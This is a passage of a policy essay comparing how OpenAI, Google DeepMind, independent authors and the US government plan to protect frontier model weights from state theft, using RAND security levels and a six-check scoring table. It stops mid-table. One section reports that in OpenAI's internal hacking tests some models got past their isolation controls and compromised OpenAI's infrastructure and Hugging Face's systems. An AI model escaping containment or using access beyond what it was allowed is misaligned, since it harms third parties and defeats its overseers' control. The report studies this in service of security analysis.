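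OpenAI commits to having third parties validate its security controls regularly and to publishing summaries of the findings. Readers could learn a lot from these summaries if OpenAI reported, for example, that testers with the resources of a criminal group had failed to reach the weights. AI Lab Watch asked for such statements. It also noted that OpenAI had declined to disclose security incidents in the past, and the public learned of a 2023 intrusion into the company's internal messages only from press reports a year later.

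### The first Critical model

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It introduced stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

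OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, so it is debatable whether this counts as a halt. A strict reader might expect all development of Astra to stop until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that the new controls were the standard, since the framework doesn't require it to publish one. But then outsiders can't compare what OpenAI did with what Critical is supposed to require.

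OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. On 18 August, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

The title of the Axios report refers to an incident that shaped much of OpenAI's security work that summer. During internal tests of hacking ability, some of OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI responded by separating risky work from the internet, reducing standing access and testing its defences continuously with its own models.

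OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". This definition concerns containing a model, but many of the same controls, especially the limits on network connections, would also help to keep thieves out. OpenAI says they protect its research environment from attacks. Because of these measures, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a company that wants to stay ahead has to weigh against the risk of having a model stolen.

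OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies two dangers that its safeguards must cover: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. It does not include theft, although a thief with a private copy would get around most of the protections against malicious use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how much those protections limit the model. In one test, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw could be exploited. It completed 92 per cent with the looser settings that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. Someone who had the weights and removed the safeguards could presumably get closer to 92 per cent.

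State hackers would find such a model very useful. Anthropic's 2025 argument about biological weapons, that states already have experts, is much weaker for hacking, because intelligence services never have enough hacking experts.

OpenAI devotes two short paragraphs of the system card to security controls. It has "dedicated detections and controls" against anyone taking the weights out, and programmes for threat intelligence and insider risk. It also reports that it has encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the copies saved during training, and tightened access to them. It doesn't name the attackers these measures are meant to stop. Yet when it discusses biological weapons in the card, it distinguishes lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders, so it evidently doesn't consider naming kinds of attacker too sensitive in general.

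### Copies in partner countries

OpenAI has tried to widen the coalition since May 2025 through OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps other governments build data centres and use its models. Partner countries also commit to investing in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project in the United States. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which isn't a democracy, so the programme is broader than the coalition in Altman's article.

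Data centres abroad can make a lead more useful, because allies get AI that they might otherwise buy from China and OpenAI gets more computing power. But a data centre needs a copy of a model's weights to run it, so each new site adds a building, a workforce and a set of suppliers that a thief could target. The host government also has legal power over the site, and its security services may be easier for a rival state to penetrate than those of the United States.

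OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a paper on its approach to security for the programme, saying it understands the "unique security considerations" of these partnerships. It calls protecting its models a continuous commitment. Its defences cover information security, governance and physical infrastructure, and "scale with the capabilities of our models". They include "state-of-the-art protections" such as security built into the hardware. This at least shows that OpenAI considers the security of its models part of its deal with partner countries. But a reader can't tell from "state-of-the-art" whether a site abroad would withstand an attack by a state.

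Habryka pointed out that the companies hosting Anthropic's models have physical access to the machines because they run the data centres. The same applies to OpenAI's partners. Anthropic's 2025 warning against storing weights in authoritarian countries also seems to apply to a site in the Emirates.

The danger that a data centre abroad poses to the lead depends on which models run there. If OpenAI kept its newest model at home and sent partners one that was a year old, a theft would do little damage to its lead. It could also serve partners over the internet from the United States, which would keep every copy at home but give them less control and perhaps a slower service. Partners will want the newest model on their own soil. OpenAI's promise that security scales with capability may mean that the best models go only to the best-protected sites. OpenAI could say so directly, and publish what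 a site must withstand before it receives a model at each threshold.

### No stated level against states

OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework is more specific than the first about model weights. OpenAI encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It screens and trains staff, watches for unusual activity, and by default restricts what can leave the environments where models run.

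Encrypting the weights in storage and in transit doesn't protect them while they are in use, which is the hardest case. OpenAI's 2024 post proposed tying decryption to approved chips to address this. The company may have made progress on that since, but the new framework doesn't mention it.

The public framework also fails to name attackers, promising only "appropriate" measures to protect critical assets from unauthorised access. The European code of practice asks signatories to define which threat actors their security should stop. Regulators may well have seen such a definition, since OpenAI describes the framework as the public summary of a longer document.

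OpenAI continues to test its defences. On 2 November 2026, it announced a security sprint in which researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. This is encouraging and could produce evidence that outsiders lack. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement what sort of attacker the researchers would imitate.

OpenAI doesn't say in the two frameworks, the April strategy paper or the Astra system card whether it could stop a state from stealing its models today. If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer can stop the most capable states, then OpenAI can't either, but Anthropic can't see OpenAI's defences in detail. The outside estimate that put OpenAI slightly above SL2 was a guess, as its author said.

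### Scores on the six checks

The first, fifth and sixth scores are for Altman's article, which does at least as well on each as the April 2026 strategy paper. The other scores are for OpenAI's security documents.

| Check | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead claimed | 1 | Names China and Russia, but gives no length |
| Attackers in scope | 1 | Names insiders and leaves states to inference |
| Present level stated | 1 | Judges its safeguards for Astra sufficient and lists certifications, without a link to attackers |
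| Commitment or recommendation | 0 | Promises a Critical standard, but leaves unclear whether it would cover states |
| Gap stated in the strategy itself | 1 | Says American companies need better security against theft, but not which attackers OpenAI can't stop |
| Consequence for the lead | 1 | Says the coalition needs security to keep its lead, but not how much a theft would cost |

The score for attackers in scope is generous. The phrase "external and internal adversaries" is so vague that a 0 would also be fair. The April paper would get a 0 for the lead, because it names no rival country and describes the lead only as "temporary". It would also get a 0 for the consequence, since it presents theft as a safety problem without saying how theft would affect the lead.

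OpenAI does better than Anthropic's 2028 paper on the last two checks and worse than Anthropic's security documents on the middle three. The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI an easy way to improve. It would earn full marks on the attackers in scope by specifying in one sentence whether the Critical standard is meant to stop state operations, and which ones.

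## Google DeepMind's recommended security levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is clearer than OpenAI about which thieves its security should stop. It recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each dangerous capability and explains why. But the recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google leaves itself several ways to apply less security than it recommends. It also argues for a lead so briefly that it may not have a lead strategy.

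### "Democracies should lead"

On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, published a post about the company's approach to responsible AI. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and equality. They didn't name a rival country or say how long a lead should last.

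Hassabis and Manyika claim much less than Amodei and Altman. They say democracies should lead in AI, but they don't explain what democracies would do with a lead or what would go wrong without one. Google appears not to have published anything comparable to Anthropic's 2028 paper. Theft would still undermine the goal Hassabis and Manyika state, because democracies would struggle to stay ahead if an autocracy had copied their models.

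Google published version 2.0 of its safety framework on the same day as the post. The framework is about preventing severe harm, and the current version doesn't discuss which countries should lead. In it, Google calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good". On that view, protecting any developer's model helps everyone. Someone who wants democracies to lead cares much more about whose model is stolen and who steals it.

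### A security level for each danger

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which Google still called the latest in August. It is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. Google recommends a security level for each.

| What the model can do | Security level | Google's main reasons |
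|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A theft or leak could be highly damaging, but the people it would help most are unlikely to be strong thieves |
| Help with high-impact cyber attacks enough to cause severe harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but defenders can adapt, and higher security would cost innovation |
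| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm builds up slowly and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, but the speed-up depends on more than the weights |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach much greater capabilities |

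Google created the "2+" level by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. Google's examples include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, staff who can respond to incidents at any hour, and test attacks that imitate advanced persistent threats.

RAND assigns roughly these attackers to SL3. Google may have recommended 2+ instead because of the extra controls described in its footnote on level 3. At that level, Google may add measures that prevent any one person from reaching the weights alone and that stop data from leaving. A company at 2+ would therefore treat insiders as a threat without necessarily having the controls that make insider theft hardest.

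Level 4 is the lowest level on RAND's scale that is meant to stop states from stealing a model, and it does not cover their top-priority operations. Google recommends this level for a model that it says could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. A government that agreed with Google about the model's power would probably make stealing it a top priority.

### The people who gain most from a theft

In the weapons entry, Google bases the recommended security level on who would gain most from the stolen model and how capable they would be of stealing it. An amateur who needs a model's help to make a biological weapon probably can't break into Google. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025, and both companies have to assume that a more capable thief wouldn't pass the model on.

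The argument has a bigger problem when the thief wants a strategic advantage, because Google bases the security level on one capability and a thief takes the whole model. A new Gemini model that passed only the weapons threshold would presumably also be one of the best in the world at programming and analysis, and a rival government might want it for those abilities alone. Google would still recommend only level 2+, because those abilities aren't on its list of dangers.

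Google says the recommended levels address only severe risks, and that other security considerations may lead it to protect a model more strictly. It says its actual defences "may commonly exceed" these levels, and it has an obvious commercial reason to guard Gemini. But it doesn't say how much stronger those defences are, so a government that relied on a democratic lead couldn't factor the extra protection into its plans.

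Google is unusually open about the risk from states in the cyber entry, where it says that models able to greatly assist cyber attacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It then argues that defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences and society could adapt, so higher security, which would hinder innovation, is "likely not warranted".

This is a reasonable argument about total damage. If banks and hospitals use equally good AI to repair their systems, a stolen model will find fewer flaws to exploit. But some of this adaptation depends on knowing about the theft, which the developer may never notice. Defenders also need time, which is why OpenAI wants to give them the best models before attackers have anything similar. A state with a stolen copy could start looking for flaws on the same day as the defenders.

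The argument also leaves out how the theft changes the balance of power between countries. Even if defenders keep up and no attack succeeds, the thief gains an espionage tool it would otherwise have had to build, and the leader loses its exclusive advantage. Google can leave this out of a framework about severe harm, but anyone who wants democracies to stay ahead has to consider it.

### Models that speed up AI research

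Applying Google's method in the weapons entry to AI research leads to a very different result. Those who would gain most from a model that speeds up research have plenty of chips and experienced AI researchers. They are mostly large companies and powerful states. Powerful states are the strongest thieves on RAND's scale, so matching security to those who would benefit would require at least level 4, but Google recommends level 3, which covers criminal groups and insiders.

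Google DeepMind openly warns that unrestricted access to such a model could significantly help a thief progress to more powerful ones, and that the effects on society's ability to govern AI could be long-lasting. It recommends no more than level 3 because it expects the speed-up to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". The weights would therefore be less useful without the software, experiments and habits that Google has built around them.

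This argument has some merit, because a thief would need time to build its own workflows. But a leading Chinese developer already has research tools and engineers, and it could use a better model with them. Google's argument is strongest for a thief with no AI industry, who could hardly use the model for research anyway.

The wording of the threshold may also delay the protection. A model reaches the acceleration level once it "has been used" to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated. By then, the model has been valuable to a rival for some time. Google sets earlier alert thresholds to warn that a critical level is near, and it may use evidence from its own research as well as tests. Those warnings would have to come early enough for Google to improve its security before the acceleration became apparent.

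Google does not repeat its point about workflows when it discusses a model that can automate a whole research team. It says a thief with adequate computing power could reach capabilities far beyond the others on the list "in a short amount of time". It therefore recommends "exceptional security" even if this substantially hinders innovation. This comes close to describing how a single theft could let a rival overtake the leader. Google's phrase "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and a model might automate the easiest team's work long before the hardest team's.

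### What security costs in innovation

Google mentions harm to innovation in four of the five entries. In three, it treats this harm as a reason not to recommend a higher security level, and in the fourth, on full automation, it accepts the harm. It doesn't estimate how large the harm would be, and other companies have published little that would help with an estimate. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its security work in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic studied how much extreme security would slow its staff but didn't publish a figure.

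Strong security can shorten a company's lead even if nobody tries to steal anything. If a researcher has to wait for a second person's approval before every experiment, the company runs fewer experiments, and a rival without such rules catches up a little.

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead, and stronger security would slow its research by 10 per cent for two years. It would lose about 2.4 months of progress. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, then by this rough calculation the security is worth having as long as it cuts the chance of a theft over those two years by more than 20 percentage points (2.4 divided by 12). With a 24-month lead, the threshold falls to 10 points.

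These numbers are invented. A theft would usually erase only part of the lead, because the thief may lack chips and the developer will release a better model later. If it erased half the lead, the security would have to cut the chance of theft by twice as much to be worthwhile. But the longer the lead, the more there is to lose and the weaker Google's argument becomes. The argument is strongest in a close race, where a delay of a few months could make a company lose its place and a thief would gain only a few months. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would justify considerably more spending on security than a three-month lead.

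### What the qualifications do to the promise

Google follows RAND's security goals but not its lists of measures. It says its controls at each level will be "generally aligned" with the matching goal, and it expects the measures to change as research progresses. The goals make it clear which attackers each level covers, but they are harder to audit than a list of measures, because finding out whether a company could stop a criminal group requires attacking it. Google tests its infrastructure with simulated attacks, though the framework doesn't commit it to publishing the results.

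The levels are also minimums for "the field of frontier AI", so Google is making quite a strong judgement that nobody should protect such a model with less. It is a weak promise, though, because it is addressed to a whole industry and Google can only keep its own part.

At level 4, Google goes further and says the protection "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It thinks all its recommendations would be "of limited social utility" if only some developers followed them. This argument, like Anthropic's version, fails if the company making it is well ahead, because a thief who wanted the best model would have to steal it from that company. Google's framework has no pledge for that case, whereas Anthropic at least makes one.

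The most important qualification is in the rules for accepting risk, which let a model at a critical level go ahead if its security reaches the recommended level "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One ground for that assessment is that Google's protections "match or exceed" those on other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Suppose Google and two competitors could all automate a research team and all protected their weights at SL2. Google could judge its own security adequate, though it would be two levels below its recommendation, and the competitors could cite Google's security to justify their own. OpenAI has a comparable exception but has to say publicly when it uses it, which Google doesn't promise to do.

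Google can also accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. This makes sense for a model that is no better than what anyone can already download, because there is no lead to protect. But Google doesn't limit the exception to such models, so in principle it could publish the weights of a model that rivals couldn't match, and they would no longer need to steal them.

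Google's security condition is broader than some of its protections against misuse, which it requires only when it releases a model to outsiders. The condition also covers "further development", so it applies to models that Google keeps for itself, which may be the ones most worth stealing. The weakness is that Google clearly commits to a full capability assessment only before a model's first external release. Google says it also manages risks during development "as appropriate", but a model in internal use could pass a threshold some time before anyone formally assesses it.

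Unnamed "governance functions" inside the company make these decisions. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new 2+ level but calls the governance section thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

### Four versions in two years

Google was the third leading AI company to adopt a safety framework, according to the same review. It published version 1.0 in May 2024. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists its four areas of risk as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The later versions changed the protection against theft as follows:

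- **Version 2.0 (February 2025)** recommended a security level for each critical capability, which made it possible to see where Google thought theft mattered most.
- **Version 3.0 (September 2025)** added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers. It already recommended SL4 for fully automated research, with the same condition that the whole field take it on.
- **Version 3.1 (April 2026)** raised the levels for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation to 2+. It also introduced a lower tier of "tracked" capabilities, without recommending a security level for them.

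The latest changes improve protection against criminals and insiders. Google's list of changes includes no increase in the recommended security level for models that speed up or automate AI research, which would be the most useful to a country trying to catch up.

Google announced version 3.1 of the framework in a note added to Google DeepMind (2025), its post about the previous version. A trade publication covered the change five months later, in September 2026. The headline of that article, Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, makes a recommendation sound like something Google had already done. Google raised the level it recommends for models that reach certain thresholds, but it didn't say in the framework that it had raised its own security to 2+.

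### What Google reports about Gemini

Google's models have been getting close to some of these thresholds. ConductAtlas quotes the February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the August card for a later model, reported alert thresholds for both cyber attacks and weapons.

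The weapons result was fairly close to the critical level. Some experts who tested Gemini 3.7 Flash got accurate, usable information at every stage of both scenarios Google examined. Google still placed the model below that level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. On AI research, Google found that the model could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't combine them into a whole project without human help.

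Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore didn't reach any capability level for which Google recommends a specific security level. The model card doesn't state a security level either, although readers of the framework might assume that Google's current models have at least 2+, the lowest it recommends. A state could want a model like this for its general abilities long before the model reached a critical capability level.

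Google released the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, in October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. That suggests Google doesn't think it's time for level 3 yet, let alone level 4.

Outsiders trying to judge Google's current security have an earlier statement that it had implemented SL2, which the Effective Altruism Forum post on company safeguards accepted. In the 2026 framework, Google says only that it implements "state-of-the-art security mitigations". It may have reached 2+ or gone well beyond it, but the framework doesn't specify which.

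### Scores on the six checks

The scores for the lead, the gap and the consequence are for the February 2025 passage on democratic leadership, and the other scores are for Google's security statements.

| Check | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead claimed | 0 | Wants democracies to lead, but gives no rival or margin |
| Attackers in scope | 2 | Ties each level to RAND's goals, which specify the state operations covered |
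| Present level stated | 1 | Has claimed SL2, but gives no current level in the 2026 framework |
| Commitment or recommendation | 1 | Recommends SL4 for automated research, on condition that the whole field adopts it |
| Gap stated in the strategy itself | 0 | Doesn't mention theft |
| Consequence for the lead | 0 | Draws none |

A stricter scorer could give Google a 1 instead of a 2 for attackers in scope, because readers have to consult RAND's report to learn that level 3 excludes states and level 4 covers only their routine operations. The 2 seems right because Google also discusses state thieves directly in the cyber entry and explains why it doesn't recommend more protection against them.

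Google's scores of zero are less damaging than they would be for Anthropic's 2028 paper. Anthropic asks governments to adopt policies that depend on a lead of a certain length, so leaving out theft could mislead them about whether the policies will work. Google makes no such request in the passage and claims little about a lead, so it has less to disclose about how it might lose one.

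## Plans by independent authors and by the US government

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own defences, which gives them reasons to be careful about what they publish. Independent authors can write about theft more freely, and several have. They have no security of their own to disclose, so the check for their plans is whether each one states the gap at the laboratories it relies on.

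### A lead of one to two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He wants the United States to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, well before China. In his chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he says a lead of one to two years would let the United States spend perhaps six extra months on safety research at the most dangerous point. He thinks a lead of only one to two months would leave no time for this.

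He thought the laboratories were failing badly at protecting that lead, and called them "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies" (amateurs who use other people's hacking tools), let alone North Korea or China. That description is partly rhetoric. His best evidence is that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the strongest security of any laboratory, rated itself at the time at the lowest of its own five security levels.

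Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a model that can automate AI research. China could use it to speed up its own work even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". He doesn't count on the American advantage in chips to limit the loss. He thinks China may well be better at building enormous data centres, so an equally good model might be all it needs to win.

He was less worried about the models of the time. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 wouldn't have helped China much, but that the research ideas behind the next models could help it as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

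Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that security slows innovation too much, which Google DeepMind uses to justify its lower security levels. He argues that a laboratory that slows its research by 10 per cent loses ground to its American competitors, but if they all slow down together, the country still moves at 90 per cent of its old pace and keeps what it discovers. This is a strong argument for making every company adopt the same protections at once. It is less useful for deciding how much security is worthwhile, because he compares successful protection with the instant theft of everything.

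The protections he describes go far beyond what any company has promised. Data centres for training and running models would have no outside connections and would be guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in rooms built for classified material. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China would probably still get the weights after a private crash programme on security, if stealing them were its top priority, and that getting the chance below 10 per cent would take more or less a government project.

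He says openly that if the United States can build superintelligence before its defences against theft are ready, it will have to either build it knowing that China would get it too, or wait for the defences and perhaps lose its lead.

### Sabotage in place of a lead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think a government project to win the AI race would be a mistake. They argue that China could see such a project from space and would not wait quietly for the United States to finish it. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta.

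"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on deterrence where Aschenbrenner relies on a lead. It argues that if one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that no country would try because all of them know this. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Its ladder of hostile acts rises from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres, with the theft of model weights classed as covert sabotage.

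Hendrycks and colleagues can be very frank about security because their plan doesn't need one country to have sole access to the best models. They call stopping the most capable states "implausible" and propose protecting weights only from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders who would leak a model on principle. Keeping out a superpower could take years of extreme effort. It would also drive away talent, because at most American AI companies more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a clearance. Moving the remaining staff to an isolated site might provoke the sabotage the plan is meant to avoid. If a rival does steal a model, Hendrycks and colleagues would have the superpowers compete in other areas, such as making chips and drones.

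Hendrycks and colleagues' treatment of theft has a weakness, though. Sabotage slows the leader down, while theft leaves the leader's model intact and gives the thief a copy. A state that stole a model to check a rival's bid for dominance would have moved closer to making its own bid. And if China can take American models, keeping them away from terrorists depends on how well China guards its copies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both countries would want to keep models from terrorists, which seems right, but American companies have found that wanting to protect a model is not enough.

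Deterrence also works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on this kind of deterrence, argues that if the projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could deter one another only by threatening ballistic attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Many defences against theft also protect against sabotage. If the United States built the defences Aschenbrenner asks for, it would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on, so a government can't simply adopt both plans.

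### A theft in February 2027

*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a forecast written as a story by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. It is unusually specific about what a theft would do to a lead, but it isn't a lead strategy, because its authors say it isn't a recommendation. *Security Forecast*, by one of the co-authors (Dean, 2025), explains the reasoning behind the story's security levels.

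| Date in the story | OpenBrain's security | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | SL2, with work under way on SL3 | Could speed up its research by nearly 50 per cent if it stole the current model |
| Mid-2026 | SL3 | About six months behind, with about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI |
| February 2027 | SL3 until the theft | Steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of research into better methods |
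| Rest of 2027 | SL4, with work under way on SL5 | Two to three months behind |

In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence expects to be able to steal a model only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its defences. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that they may not be able to reach. They wait for Agent-2 and steal it. OpenBrain detects the theft, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy, so they would presumably expect the cyberattacks to do more damage.

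The United States loses about half its lead, or a little more, because of the theft. A month later, OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3, while DeepCent is still working to run Agent-2 efficiently on far fewer chips. OpenBrain also closes many of its data centres' fast outside connections, so another such theft would take more than three months.

With Agent-3, OpenBrain improves its methods about four times as fast as it would without AI, so its remaining lead of two to three months is equivalent to eight to twelve months of progress in methods without AI. The same number of months can therefore represent very different advantages, which matters for any plan that gives its lead in months, including Anthropic's hope for 12 to 24 months.

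It is harder to say how much weight to put on the story. Its authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they decided that the theft would succeed and how far the lead would shrink. Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops, and they agreed strongly that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may be more worried about this than their colleagues, though.

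The authors have changed their dates more than once. In July 2025, they pushed back their median date for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers by a year and a half. In November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their medians had been somewhat later. Neither note changed the theft in the story. A year later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, revised its forecasts again, this time making them much earlier. Everyone who wrote that update now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

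If the original dates in *AI 2027* were right, China would steal Agent-2 four to five months before July 2027, Anthropic's deadline for most of its security improvements.

### How high to set the bar

Unlike the independent authors, Sam Bowman works for an AI lab. He is a safety researcher at Anthropic, and his 2024 essay *The Checklist* sets out what he thinks the company must get right as AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. The plan depends on Anthropic staying at the frontier, because Bowman thinks much of its safety work needs access to the best models. He doesn't say how long a lead Anthropic would need, and one reader complained that he hadn't explained why it needed to be at the frontier.

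Bowman was candid about security. He wrote that early versions of this AI would need protection against "all but the most sophisticated nation-state-level attacks", and he expected their weights to be among the most sought-after resources in history.

Greenblatt objected in the comments that the two statements are inconsistent, because the most sophisticated states would try hardest to steal weights that valuable. Once AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive, he wants at least SL5, and stronger protection within about a year. Bowman's bar sounded to him like SL4, which is meant to stop only routine state operations.

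Greenblatt's argument is stronger. Bowman described his bar as roughly the most that Anthropic could do "without heavily interfering with our research and deployment efforts", so he based it partly on how much disruption the company could tolerate. The same objection applies to Anthropic's current recommendation of roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

In a discussion of another post, *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, Greenblatt asked for "fully state-proof" security. A commenter called jbash, who said he had worked in formal security, replied that no such thing exists. Greenblatt then dropped the word "fully" and defined state-proof security as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a Chinese operation ranking among the country's top three cyberattacks of the year would fail to steal the weights over two years. He thought SL5 roughly met this standard.

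That didn't satisfy jbash, who doubted that anyone could protect a file in regular use from such an attacker for two years, even with every measure RAND lists. He also expected companies to refuse the isolation those measures require. In his experience, organisations that wanted very high assurance would reject the only way to get it, then adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent.

Neither man offered data, and they disagree more about the odds than about what a company should try to do. But jbash's prediction about isolation has held up fairly well, given Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks in May 2026. The company has since become more hopeful about part of the idea, though.

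Greenblatt's definition also shows how much a level's name can leave unclear. In Dean's version of the scale, a company reaches a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching attacker from taking the weights in under two months. If the risk were the same and independent in each two-month period, the company would have only a 54 per cent chance of preventing theft for two years. A developer could therefore meet Dean's definition of SL5 and fall well short of the 80 to 90 per cent that Greenblatt wants.

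### What Washington has published

Aschenbrenner thinks companies can stop states from stealing their models only with the government's help, and Dean's workshop polls showed broad agreement that companies will probably need that help to reach SL5. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND for a similar view, and notes that a US congressional commission has called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The US government also wants to lead, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement from President Trump that the country must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

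Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that under the plan the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is to help developers protect their technology from hackers who want to steal or sabotage it. CAISI is to do this with the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. It has since worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on security, according to NIST, its parent agency. LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised the plan's emphasis on security at the laboratories and cited Aschenbrenner on why it was needed.

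The government wants much stricter security for its own data centres. The plan calls for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, which must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. RAND describes the attackers SL5 is meant to stop in similar terms. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that has convened a task force on SL5, welcomed the idea but pointed out that private laboratories need the same protection.

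Four months earlier, Anthropic had asked for federal standards that would cover AI companies' clusters. But the government meant its standard for defending against states to apply to military and intelligence data centres, while most of the models a rival would want to steal are at private companies.

The help offered to those companies is also uncertain. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Action Plan doesn't require agencies or companies to do anything, so it can't by itself guarantee money for a laboratory's defences. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI had struggled as its parent agency lost AI and security researchers, which leaves it poorly equipped to help protect laboratories against a major intelligence service.

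The government became more involved in 2026 but kept to voluntary measures, at least in public. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June creating a voluntary framework for frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. A review at that point could reveal that a model is worth stealing, but the weights exist for some time before release, and a thief could take them then.

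On 29 September, the president and six AI companies signed an accord on the safety of "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The internal controls could include protection for model weights, but each company would judge its own controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said that day that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

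The government may be asking for more in private. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that the administration still hadn't released its AI framework, which he regards as a licensing system in practice. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The framework could require protection against theft by states. The government could reasonably keep the details of such a requirement secret, but hiding whether one exists is harder to justify, because allies and voters then can't tell whether anyone is protecting the dominance that the president promises.

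In its published documents, the US government sets a standard for protecting its own data centres against theft by states. It offers AI companies advice and lets them decide how much protection to use.

### Frankness and a route to security

The table compares the three independent plans with the Action Plan.

| Plan | Lead relied on | Gap stated in the strategy itself | Consequence for the lead |
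|---|---|---|---|
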